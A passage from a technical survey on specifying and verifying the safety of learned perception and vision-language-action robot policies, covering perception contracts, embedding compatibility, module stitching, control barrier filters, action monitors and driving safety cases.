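Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images to measure how often it confused the ranges. According to the probabilities they give for one version of the network, it gets both ranges right in this situation about 31% of the time (0.602 × 0.516, treating the two errors as independent, as their model does). It gives one of the three permitted estimates about 74% of the time. This network would therefore meet the weaker requirement more than twice as often as it would get both ranges right, but it would still violate that requirement about a quarter of the time.

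Computing the assumption took under a tenth of a second for the nine possible outputs and 82 seconds for 303. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using it to test the network and to monitor it in operation. The aircraft's true position isn't available during taxiing, so the monitor uses a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. It stops the system when the sequence of estimates is no longer provably safe. The probability of a stop approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The guarantee is strong within a simplified model of the aircraft, but an aircraft with this monitor may rarely finish a long taxi.

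### From the reading back to the true value

During operation, the robot has the perceived value and must estimate what the true value could be. An inverse perception contract gives the robot a set that contains the true value with high probability. If the camera system in the gripper example reports 20 mm, the set runs from 12 to 28 mm.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried this on a real quadcopter landing on a pad. The vision software located a printed marker on the pad, with errors mainly from the delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. The team used 5,000 recordings with a known pad position to train a small network to output an ellipsoid around the likely true position. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box; otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It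 landed safely in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for a version that always used the first reading.

The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of the test measurements. Sun and colleagues then increased the camera's buffer from one frame to five, which makes its images older. The miss rate rose to 11.05%, though the vision software and the contract had not changed.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the inverse to correct a car's perception while it drives. For each reading of the distance to the car ahead, the position in the lane and the heading, their method lists the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were real. If the car ahead could be anywhere from 18 to 26 m away, the controller brakes as if the distance were 18 m. They prove that this keeps the car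 safe as long as the list always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

Miao and colleagues collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings in a driving simulator and tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the learned perception, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in the 45 combinations with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, they report, the list sometimes omitted the true state. Overall, it contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data.

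Nine of those 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three used the same perception software. This suggests an error outside the contract can be dangerous with one controller and harmless with another. A supplier selling a perception component to several customers therefore cannot judge its safety from its error rate alone.

### Probabilistic contracts for black-box components

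Most of these methods treat a contract as something a component either meets or doesn't. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, attach a probability to it instead, so that a component may meet its contract in, say, at least 99% of simulated runs. The evidence can come from tests, from a proof that a computer checks, or from an assumption such as a manufacturer's data sheet. If one contract holds with probability at least $p_1$ and another with at least $p_2$, both hold together with probability at least

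$$p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

If the brakes work 99% of the time and the distance measurement works 96% of the time, both work at least 95% of the time, even if they tend to fail on different occasions.

Their main example is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy for sufficiently wide vehicles, and the laser's supplier guarantees its accuracy in clear air. Nobody guarantees anything about the camera. The system uses the middle of the three reported distances. If the true distance is 20 m and the sensors report 20.3, 19.8 and 35 m, the result is 20.3 m. Whenever two readings are within the permitted error, the middle one is too, so if the radar and laser are accurate, the result is within the permitted error however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues proved this step formally.

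Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes. Those scenes needed no testing, so Vin and colleagues spent all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. They could then claim, at the same confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, up from 91.55% when they tested every scene. For a simulated drone flying along a wall, the lower bound rose less, from 99.61% to 99.81%.

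The improvement comes from what is known about the radar and laser and does not require a specification for the learned component. The experiment did not include a learned camera component, since the simulated camera reported the true distance plus random noise. Vin and colleagues state that their results hold only for the simulated system. The method is still useful for combining evidence, but someone has to supply the evidence about a real network.

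### What conformance from data proves

Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to turn a sample into a bound. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent samples lies inside the contract's sets, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true fraction is

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the landing system, with $\hat p = 92.4\%$, $n = 40{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$, the deduction is 0.9 percentage points, leaving about 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality applies to sets chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the sets to those samples. With so many samples, the difference is probably small.

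The safety proof, however, requires every reading during a flight to conform. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings as a check, and 410 of about 30,000 readings fell outside the sets. If these were spread evenly, each landing had about 14, so the proof's condition probably failed in most of them. The aircraft still met the safety requirement every time, and it left the region calculated in the proof in only one landing. This is encouraging evidence that the aircraft tolerates occasional outliers, but 30 flights on their own show only that the failure rate is likely below about 10%.

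The gripper tolerates errors less well. Suppose it is 11 mm from the line before its third correction and the camera system reports 60 mm. The arm moves back by 30 mm, and the fingers close 19 mm off on the other side. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of violating the contract, about 3% of picks contain at least one violation in their three corrections.

A measured conformance of 99%, like a count of successful rollouts, holds only for the mix of states and conditions in the sample. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation, and the quadcopter's camera buffer shows that even a small change can matter. The contract's advantage over rollouts is that engineers can collect the data on the perception component alone, often from single images, and know from the sufficiency proof which errors matter.

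### A unit and a true value

All these contracts describe a physical quantity at the interface, and in every case the researchers had the true value to compare it with.

| System | Value at the interface | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (Hsieh and colleagues) | Distance from lane centre, heading angle | Simulator |
| Automatic landing (Li and colleagues) | Aircraft position and orientation | Simulator |
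| Taxiing (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Metres from centre line, degrees of heading error | Labelled images |
| Quadcopter landing (Sun and colleagues) | Position of the landing pad | Measurement before the flights |
| Cruise control (Miao and colleagues) | Distance to the car ahead, lane position, heading angle | Simulator |
| Emergency braking (Vin and colleagues) | Distance to the car ahead | Simulator |

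Conformance requires this true value, because no one can check that a reading is within 8 mm without knowing what it should have been. Sufficiency depends on the unit, because an engineer must be able to calculate where the arm goes when the reading is 8 mm too high. It also depends on a controller simple enough to analyse, such as a steering formula or the rule "move back by half of $y$".

In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the action head is a large neural network, and the embeddings it receives have no unit or measured true value that an engineer could use to list the permitted embeddings.

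## Attempts to write a contract for embeddings

A perception contract, like the one for the gripper's offset, sets a permitted error in millimetres. Embeddings have no unit, but an engineer can still write a contract for them by specifying something else. The table lists six candidates, ordered roughly from least to most informative about the robot's movements.

| Contract | What someone checks | Who can check it | What it leaves unsaid about the world |
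|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Array size, number type, scaling | Anyone, with a few lines of code | Whether the numbers depend on the picture at all |
| Numerical reproduction | Distance from the supplier's recorded embeddings for the same images | A customer with the weights and the recordings | Whether the recorded embeddings were any good |
| Training range | Each number lies between the lowest and highest values seen in training | Anyone with the training embeddings, even during operation | Whether the embedding fits the current picture |
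| Agreement with a reference version | A network built for the old embeddings works as well with the new ones | The owner of that network | Mistakes that the old version already made |
| Named concepts | One concept scores higher than another, such as "wheels" above "ears" | Someone with a second VLM and labelled images | Distances in millimetres, and whether the concept scores are right |
| Safe set | The action head moves the robot safely from this embedding | Someone with the action head and the true state of the scene | Little about the hazard in question, but it applies to one action head only |

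### Format and numerical reproduction

A format contract for one layer of π0.5's backbone might require 2,048 numbers per token, stored as 16-bit values, with an average size in a stated range. Checking these requirements catches wiring mistakes, but a backbone with random weights could pass.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* that embeddings from two models can have the same format and still not be comparable. They worked on face recognition, where a network turns a photo into an embedding of 128 numbers and the software compares two faces by the distance between their embeddings. They trained an old model on half of the people in a dataset of 1.7 million photos, and a new model of the same design on everyone in it. At a threshold where one in 10,000 pairs of different people passed as a match, the old model recognized 77.86%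 of the true matches and the new one 86.96%. When one face in each pair went through the new model and the other through the old one, the rate was 0.0%.

Numerical reproduction is stricter because it fixes the weights. The supplier records the embeddings $z_{\text{ref}}$ for some test images, and the customer's computer has to reproduce them within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert z - z_{\text{ref}} \rVert \le \varepsilon \lVert z_{\text{ref}} \rVert.$$

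The check needs a tolerance because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Two graphics cards that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore disagree slightly. The check would expose a damaged file or a camera driver that swaps red and blue. A network that puts the part 14 mm from its true position would still pass if it did so on both computers.

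### What a distance tolerance permits

A small tolerance on the distance between embeddings can still permit a large movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has length 100 and the contract allows an error of 1%, or 1 unit. If an error of 1 unit in the most sensitive direction moves the gripper by 50 mm, a backbone can meet the contract and still send the gripper 50 mm off. The part detector was allowed an error of only 10 mm.

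Engineers could work backwards from the 10 mm if they knew the head's sensitivity $L$, the largest movement that one unit of error can cause:

$$\lVert a(z') - a(z) \rVert \le L\, \lVert z' - z \rVert.$$

With $L$ = 50 mm per unit, the tolerance has to be 0.2 units, or 0.2%. That would be safe, but it would reject many harmless embeddings, because a plain distance treats errors in all directions alike. In the toy head with weights (3, −1, 0), an error of 1 unit in the third number doesn't change the movement, while an error of 1 unit along the direction (3, −1, 0) changes it by about 3.2 mm.

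A useful $L$ is hard to compute for a real action head. The simplest provable bound multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify an error. If each of 18 layers could at most double an error, the bound would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, but a tolerance derived from this bound would have to use the larger figure.

Shen and colleagues trained a new face model with a penalty on the distance between its embeddings and those of the old model. Recognition across the two versions rose from 0.0% to only 3.10%. A later section describes a robot policy that failed on nearly equal embeddings.

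### Staying within the training range

The third candidate contract requires the embedding to resemble those the action head received in training. In the simplest version, the embedding's $i$-th number, $z_i$, must satisfy $l_i \le z_i \le u_i$, where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values recorded for that number in training. These limits form a box, and checking them takes two comparisons per number, which is fast enough to do at every control step.

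In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) built such boxes for a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as truck, car and ship. Its embedding has 512 numbers. Their first box for "truck" spanned the embeddings of all pictures the network classified as trucks, and their second spanned only those of trucks it classified correctly. They also grouped pictures that the network seemed to classify by the same internal logic, which gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

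A box contains many embeddings that no picture produces. If two numbers in an embedding always rise and fall together, the training pictures might produce (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). A box with 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners, and the embeddings of the dataset's 26,000 pictures can match almost none of them. Smaller boxes contain less empty space but can be too small to be useful. Two of the 11 truck boxes each contained a single embedding. Mangal and colleagues say that describing realistic inputs exactly in mathematical terms is an unsolved problem.

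The box also raises false alarms. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 independent images and then takes another under the same conditions. The chance that a given number in the new embedding sets a record high or low is 2/10,001. With 2,048 numbers, the average is 0.41 records per image. If the numbers varied independently, about a third of ordinary images would trigger the monitor. Wider limits would fix this but would also accept more unfamiliar embeddings.

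Even a perfect description of the training range would miss some dangerous faults. If the camera freezes, the backbone keeps producing an embedding within that range, even after the scene has changed.

### Agreement with a reference version

A supplier who replaces version 2 of a backbone with version 3 could promise that everything built on version 2 will keep working. Shen and colleagues defined this promise for faces. Let $d$ be the distance between two embeddings. A new model $\phi_{\text{new}}$ is backward compatible with $\phi_{\text{old}}$ if

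$$d(\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i), \phi_{\text{old}}(x_j)) \le d(\phi_{\text{old}}(x_i), \phi_{\text{old}}(x_j))$$

for any two photos of the same person, and the reverse inequality holds for photos of different people. The new embedding may be anywhere, provided it separates people at least as well against the old embeddings as the old model did. Because nobody can test every pair in a large collection, they settled for a measured version, in which recognition across versions has to beat recognition with the old model alone.

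They met it by changing how the new model learns. During training, a face model has a classifier on top that names the person. The developers kept the old model's classifier frozen and required the new embeddings to give the right name through it as well as through the new classifier:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{new classifier}, \phi_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L(\text{old classifier}, \phi_{\text{new}}).$$

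When embeddings from different versions were compared, recognition rose to between 80.25% and 80.59%, above the old model's 77.86%. When each compatible model's embeddings were compared only with its own, recognition was about 85%, slightly below the 86.96% of a new model trained without the constraint. A third version trained to be compatible with the second also worked with the first, though its training had not used the first version's classifier.

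The method needs the old classifier at training time, and it failed in two of the paper's tests. In one, the new model's last step set negative numbers to zero, and recognition across versions fell to 34.70%. In the other, the old and new models used different training objectives, and the result was 67.11%, below the old model's 73.27%. A VLM supplier using the method for robots would need the customer's action head, or a good substitute, while training the next backbone.

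Embeddings in a company often serve teams that the developers never planned for. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied this case with embeddings of customers and products in Amazon review data, built to predict what people would buy or review next. Other models used these embeddings for five tasks, such as predicting whether a product's average rating would exceed a threshold. The researchers trained those models once, on the first version of the embeddings, and did not update them for the four later versions.

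BC-Aligner trains each new version together with a matrix $W_k$ that converts its embeddings back into those of the previous version. A model built for the first version then receives $W_1 W_2 \cdots W_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is the new embedding. On three datasets, scores on the five tasks were on average 0.07% to 0.65% lower than with the original embeddings. Without conversion, they were 22% to 31% lower, at or slightly above the score for guessing. BC-Aligner made the embeddings about 3% worse at their original purpose. Fitting a matrix after training, with no constraint on the new version, avoided that loss, but scores on the five tasks fell by 6% to 10%.

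Small errors can grow along the chain. If converting version 2 to version 1 leaves an error $\delta_2$, and converting version 1 to version 0 leaves an error $\delta_1$, the total error is $\delta_1 + W_1\delta_2$. If the matrix $W_1$ triples lengths in the direction of $\delta_2$, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.3. Hu and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalizes errors in the directions that earlier matrices would magnify.

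The distance between converted and original embeddings tracked the losses well overall, but it did not always rank the methods correctly. On the grocery data, embeddings converted with one fitted matrix were an average distance of 4.84 from the originals, and the tasks lost 15.7%. Unconverted embeddings were closer, at 2.69, but the tasks lost 22.1%. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign for a developer, but a customer should test the downstream task itself.

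Agreement with a reference does not show that the reference was right. If version 2 made the arm stop 14 mm short in dim light, a version 3 that does the same still satisfies the contract.

### Fitting robot modules together

Robot researchers have tested agreement more directly by joining the front half of one policy to the back half of another, which they call stitching. If stitching worked without special preparation, a customer could buy a backbone and an action head separately.

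In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained simulated arms to push and pick up objects. One module turned the state of the object and its goal into 128 numbers, and a second module combined these with the joint angles to move the arm. When they repeated the training with the same robot and task but different random seeds, the embeddings were close to rotated or mirrored copies of each other, much as expected from the coordinate-swap example.

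The researchers removed the rotation by describing each embedding through its similarity to fixed reference situations, called anchors. If $e$ is the embedding of the current situation and $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the embeddings of the anchors, the second module receives

$$r = \big(\cos(e, e_1), \dots, \cos(e, e_k)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two arrays. Take $e = (3, 4)$ with anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A second network that rotates everything by 90 degrees has $e = (-4, 3)$ with anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and $r$ is again (0.6, 0.8).

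Success rates without further training were still low, ranging from 2.1% to 26.9% across eight combinations of robot and task. The anchors clearly helped in the three easiest combinations, but in three of the other five, the same modules did slightly better without them. A stitched arm often touched the object and then failed to finish the task.

*Perception Stitching*, by Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024), is closer to a backbone because its modules process camera images. Each policy had two cameras, and a separate network turned each image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained two policies to 100% success with different cameras or different image faults, then moved one image network from the second policy into the first. In simulation, the combined policy's average success rate ranged from 60.1% for opening a door to 97.4% for pushing a cube. The table gives the results on a real robot,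 with 20 attempts per task.

| Task | With aligned embeddings (%) | Without alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 100 | 0 |
| Push a cube | 85 | 0 |
| Lift a cube | 80 | 0 |
| Stack one cube on another | 45 | 0 |

The zeros are the clearest evidence that two image networks with the same format and the same job are not interchangeable. The other column shows that alignment can make them interchangeable enough to be useful, although even after 20 successes in 20 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

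The modules fitted because the developers had prepared both policies. They had to replay one robot's recorded movements in front of the other camera, so that the anchors showed the same moments from both views. They also added a training term that discourages the 256 numbers from varying together. Without that term, the average for stacking in simulation fell from 91.1% to 32.3%. Jian and colleagues say that replaying movements on a real robot usually takes longer than collecting new data, and that some of the failures occurred because the match was only approximate.

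This study also provides a real example like the invented 50 mm one. In the pushing task with a zoomed-in camera, the stitched policy succeeded in 100% of attempts with alignment and 8.7% without, but the plain distances between the two networks' embeddings were about the same in both cases. The cosine distance, which ignores vector length, did differ.

In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) skipped the preparation and used finished policies. They collected pairs of matching images and fitted a single matrix and offset between the two sets of embeddings. In a car-racing game, stitched policies scored between 626 and 859 points, about as well as policies trained in one piece, while stitching without the matrix gave between −49 and 351. In a spacecraft-landing game, the stitched policies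 did much worse than the originals. The researchers suspect that a slight mismatch in the embedding is enough to throw the landing off course. If so, how close the match has to be depends on the task, and a supplier can't state one figure for all customers.

### Named concepts

Only the fifth candidate gives the embedding a meaning in words. A probe needs labelled measurements for every quantity, but Mangal and colleagues obtained their concepts from a second VLM, CLIP. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get embeddings that point in similar directions.

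To find a direction for "metallic", they wrote several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", put each through CLIP's text network and averaged the results. The strength of the concept in a picture is the cosine between this direction and the picture's embedding. Suppose that CLIP had only two numbers, that "wheels" pointed along (1, 0) and "ears" along (0, 1). A picture with the embedding (4, 3) would score 0.8 for wheels and 0.6 for ears, so wheels would be stronger. Engineers can then write requirements such as

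$$\text{the network outputs “truck”} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

The network under test was a classifier separate from CLIP, so they also needed a map from its embeddings to CLIP's. In the classifier, $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns a picture $x$ into an embedding, and $f_{\text{head}}$ turns that embedding into scores for the ten classes. They fitted a matrix $M$ and an offset $d$ so that $M f_{\text{enc}}(x) + d$ came as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of $x$.

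Their theorem states that checking the requirement on the whole classifier is equivalent to checking it on the head. For a set of pictures $B$, a requirement $e$ and a concept map $rep$,

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \iff (f_{\text{head}}, \widehat{rep}, f_{\text{enc}}(B)) \models e,$$

where $\widehat{rep}$ is the same concept map applied directly to embeddings. The proof is short. Both the predicted class and the concept scores depend on the picture only through its embedding, so a statement about all pictures in $B$ is the same as one about all their embeddings. Neither the large image network nor CLIP's own image network has to enter the proof.

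The head in this case was a single layer that multiplies 512 numbers by weights and adds an offset for each of the ten classes. A solver searched the box for an embedding that the head would classify as a truck but that scored higher for ears than for wheels. If it found none, the requirement held throughout the box. Every condition was linear, so each search took at most a few seconds. The solver also measured the size of the worst violation. The requirements held only in small regions, and the researchers attribute many of the violations to unrealistic embeddings inside the boxes.

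All of this assumes that the translation into CLIP's embeddings is good. If it were perfect for every picture, the classifier's concept scores would equal CLIP's own. The translation had an $R^2$ of 0.786 on test pictures, and the researchers show it failing on a picture of a plane, which the classifier mistook for a ship. CLIP recognized the plane, but CLIP's classifier also answered "ship" when it received the translated embedding.

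Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is valid only for the meaning that the concept map gives to words such as "wheels" and "ears". They tested that interpretation statistically with 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as ranking wheels above wings for trucks. In their results for trucks, most comparisons held for nearly all test pictures, except those involving "text". They would not attempt to verify a concept that the VLM represents poorly.

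An engineer could use the same language for the robot cell and require that "a part between the fingers" score higher than "an empty gripper" whenever the action head commands a lift. This requirement would be easier to review than a list of weights. But the concept scores and the action are computed from the same embedding, so if the backbone mistakes a shadow for a part, both could be wrong and the requirement would still hold. Comparing two concepts also can't express a tolerance of 10 mm.

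### Embeddings from which the action head acts safely

The last candidate asks for exactly what a safety engineer needs. For a scene in the true state $x$, let

$$S(x) = \{\, z : \text{the motion that the action head computes from } z \text{ is safe in } x \,\}.$$

The contract requires the backbone's embedding to lie in the safe set $S(x)$. In the toy policy, suppose moving the finger more than 10 mm makes it hit the part. With the weights 3 and −1, the safe set is every embedding with $3z_1 - z_2 \le 10$. The embedding (2, 1) moves the finger 5 mm, so it is in the set, but (5, 1) moves it 14 mm and is not. Some safe embeddings are far from the usual one, so any limit on distance from the usual embedding would reject some of them. If the part is 4 mm closer, the limit on movement drops to 6 mm and the set shrinks, so checking the contract also requires knowing the true state of the scene.

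Nobody can write the set down so simply for a real action head. The head that Mangal and colleagues verified has 5,130 parameters. The action head of π0 has 300 million, is nonlinear, and runs ten times for each chunk of actions. If one camera image gives 256 tokens, as in OpenVLA, each layer of π0.5's backbone passes on 256 × 2,048, or about 524,000, numbers per image, and the 18 layers together pass on about 9.4 million.

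Even with a linear head, the error bound that can be proved grows with the number of inputs. If every weight is 0.1 mm per unit and each number in the embedding can be off by up to 0.01, the worst-case error is 512 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.5 mm, for 512 numbers and about 524 mm for 524,000. Independent errors would mostly cancel and typically add up to less than 1 mm, but a proof over a box covers every combination of errors within these limits, including the one in which they are all at their maximum and have the same sign.

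The theorem of Mangal and colleagues holds wherever engineers split the network, so they could split it just before the action head's last layer, which may be small enough for a solver to handle. The contract would then cover values computed inside the action head, so the backbone's supplier would have nothing to test.

An engineer can check a single embedding more easily by running the action head on it and examining the resulting motion. The contract is then a requirement on the policy's movements rather than on the embedding.

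## The case for specifying the whole policy instead

Supporters of whole-policy specification would place the requirement directly on the robot's movements and stop assuring the backbone separately. Engineers can state requirements only for quantities with a physical meaning, and in most VLAs the first such quantity is the motion command. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 support this approach, since both attach requirements to outputs that can contribute to a hazard.

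Some supporters would check only the commands, using limits and filters between the policy and the motors. Others would also train the policy to produce readable output, such as a subtask or a planned path, and write a specification for that too.

### Limits and filters on motion commands

For the robot cell, a requirement on actions might be "The gripper shall stay at least 5 mm above the bench and move no faster than 250 mm/s." An engineer can derive both limits from hazards, and a few lines of software can enforce them on every command, whatever network produced it. Some published policies lack even these checks. Gupta (2026) reports in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's raw outputs to the motors with no bounds check, and that π0's software streams actions without validating them.

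Keeping clear of obstacles takes a safety filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) defines it as a function that takes the current state $\mathbf s$ and the proposed action $\mathbf a$ and returns a corrected action,

$$\mathbf a_{\mathbb S}(t) = \mathbb S(\mathbf s(t), \mathbf a(t)),$$

which meets the safety requirement and deviates as little as possible from the proposal. A function $h(x)$ of the robot's physical state $x$ encodes the requirement, and the state is safe when $h(x) \ge 0$. In the cell, $h$ could be the gripper's distance from the clamp minus a margin of 20 mm.

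Many filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast $h$ may shrink. In its common step-by-step form, the rule is

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose the gripper is 60 mm from the clamp, so that $h$ is 40 mm, and let $\gamma$ be 0.25. After the next step $h$ must be at least 30 mm, so the gripper may move at most 10 mm closer. If the policy commands 25 mm, the filter allows 10 mm. On the following step it allows 7.5 mm, and the limit keeps shrinking, so the gripper slows down before it reaches the margin.

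The filter's guarantee assumes nothing about the policy, so the filter would keep the gripper off the clamp even if the backbone had random weights. A perception contract, by contrast, needs a bound on the network's error. The guarantee does assume that the arm moves as commanded and that the distance in $h$ is right. An engineer can measure the position of a bolted clamp once, but for a bottle that people move around, the filter needs a camera and a detector, and that detector needs a specification like the 10 mm one. The cell then needs a conventional perception component again, in addition to a backbone that still has no specification.

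VLAs also complicate the filter because they plan actions in chunks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that correcting one action at a time works poorly for such policies, and applies the distance constraint to a whole chunk from π0. In its example, the unfiltered robot moved straight towards its goal and knocked over a bottle, while the filtered one went round the bottle and finished the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) corrects the chunk while the action head is still turning noise into actions, so the remaining steps can adapt to the correction. This requires access to the action head, whereas a filter applied to the policy's output does not.

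A filtered robot can be safe and still fail at its job. If an obstacle blocks the way, the closest safe action may hold the arm at the obstacle's edge indefinitely, as *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out. It keeps the hard constraint and adds a preference for actions that lead round the obstacle and back to the task. Each correction can also push the robot into situations its demonstrations never covered, which *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses by training on more diverse demonstrations. An engineer who adds a filter to a tested policy has to measure the success rate again, even though the filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy.

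### Monitoring actions with SafeContract

Gupta's toolkit, SafeContract, checks actions without access to the policy's internals. A contract consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and a speed limit for each joint. The software clips each command to the bounds, reduces any change that exceeds the speed limit, and then clips to the bounds again. The last clip can break the speed limit, so someone has to decide whether the bounds or the speed limit matters more. For example, if a joint is at 120 units when its upper bound is 100 and its speed limit is 10 units per step, the speed limit step gives 110 and the last clip gives 100, a move of 20 units.

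Gupta sets the bounds from demonstrations, because hand-picked limits often cut off movements that the human experts made. The method, conformal calibration, scores each held-out recording by how unusual its actions are, then sets the limit at a high rank among the scores. With 99 scores and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest. A new score from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it stays within the limit at least 95% of the time. In Gupta's test, the bounds covered 97.9% of held-out data and were 25% tighter than a common rule of thumb, four standard deviations. The speed limit for each joint is the 99th percentile of its step-to-step changes.

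Limits calibrated this way describe what is usual, which may differ from what is safe. If the demonstrators worked fast, the 99th percentile could be well above the speed at which the arm injures a hand. About 1% of the demonstrators' movements exceed the 99th-percentile limit, so a violation is not necessarily dangerous. The engineer still has to derive limits for hazards from the machine, as with the gripper's clearance.

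Gupta tested three policies in simulation. Diffusion Policy, which refines noise into motion, and VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned set of motion codes, both performed PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a block onto a target. ACT, which predicts continuous action chunks, moved a cube with two arms. Gupta calls all three VLAs, but none has a pretrained VLM as its backbone. Gupta lists OpenVLA and π0 as untested.

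Enforcing the contract changed the success rate from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy and from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, with 200 episodes per condition. For ACT, the success rate fell from 62% to 56%, with 50 episodes per condition. None of these differences is statistically significant, but 50 episodes are too few to rule out a real six-point loss for ACT.

Gupta then asked which signals separate failed episodes from successful ones. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher signal value than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

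| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerk helps detect failures in VQ-BeT because a failing policy jumps between codes. It doesn't help with Diffusion Policy, which moves smoothly even when the motion is wrong. Gupta concludes that engineers have to match the monitor to the architecture, and recommends both jerk and reversals for policies that output tokens, but only reversals for policies that refine noise. The evidence for a steady trend across architectures is weaker than the table suggests because, as Gupta acknowledges, ACT did a different task from the other two. Each score covers a complete episode, so the results do not show how early a monitor could have stopped the robot.

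Matching the monitor to the architecture also weakens the claim that an engineer can treat the policy as a black box. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy's internals, but whoever chooses its signals has to know how the action head generates motion, and has to choose again if a customer replaces the head.

### The right motion applied to the wrong object

ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, and its speed violations predicted those failures no better than chance. According to Gupta, the robot was making physically valid movements that did not accomplish the task. He adds that a monitor that checks only actions cannot detect when a policy follows a good trajectory to the wrong target. Whether an action is right also depends on the image and the instruction.

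Sorting the cell's hazards by what a check would have to know makes the boundary visible.

| Hazard | Limit on actions | What the check has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper hits the bench | Minimum height | Joint angles |
| The arm strikes a person hard | Maximum speed and contact force | Joint speeds, measured force |
| A finger strikes the clamp | Minimum distance | Clamp position, measured once |
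| A finger strikes a bottle left on the bench | Minimum distance | The bottle's current position |
| The robot puts a metal fork in a blender | None on motion alone | What the gripper is holding |

The first three rows need no learned perception, and an engineer can specify and test them much as they would for any other industrial robot. The fourth needs a detector. In the last row, the arm could move slowly, gently and well clear of every obstacle, yet make a motion that is correct for a banana instead of the intended object.

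Filters can enforce rules about meaning as well as distance. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes an earlier system by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to semantic constraints without changing the policy. A rule such as "keep a full cup away from the laptop" is easy to express as a distance once a perception system has located both objects and detected that the cup is full. The filter's guarantee then depends on that system, which may well be another VLM.

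### Safety arguments for driving policies

Safety engineers who analyse end-to-end driving systems also find this boundary missing. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for SimLingo, a VLA that drives a simulated car from camera images. They began with the hazard analysis used in the car industry, combining five functions of the system with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

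The resulting goals divide the problem by function, situation and instruction. One branch is meant to show that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, for example at an intersection. Another is meant to show that it accepts safe ones, which is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. No branch is specifically about the backbone or the network that produces the motion. The closest goal is that SimLingo can "process information properly" from the camera, but as worded it doesn't define what to measure or what result would pass.

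Specifying the whole policy is a workable way round the missing decomposition. A tester can instruct the car to reverse towards a pedestrian and see whether it refuses, without knowing which layer made the decision. The case so far covers one system in one simulator, and Yu and colleagues plan to extend it to others.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tries to restore decomposition to the safety analysis of end-to-end driving models. It builds on System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models a machine as a control loop and looks for control actions that are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. STPA usually treats an end-to-end driving model as a single controller, which hides hazards that arise inside it. *UniSTPA* identifies internal modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and also covers data collection, training and verification.

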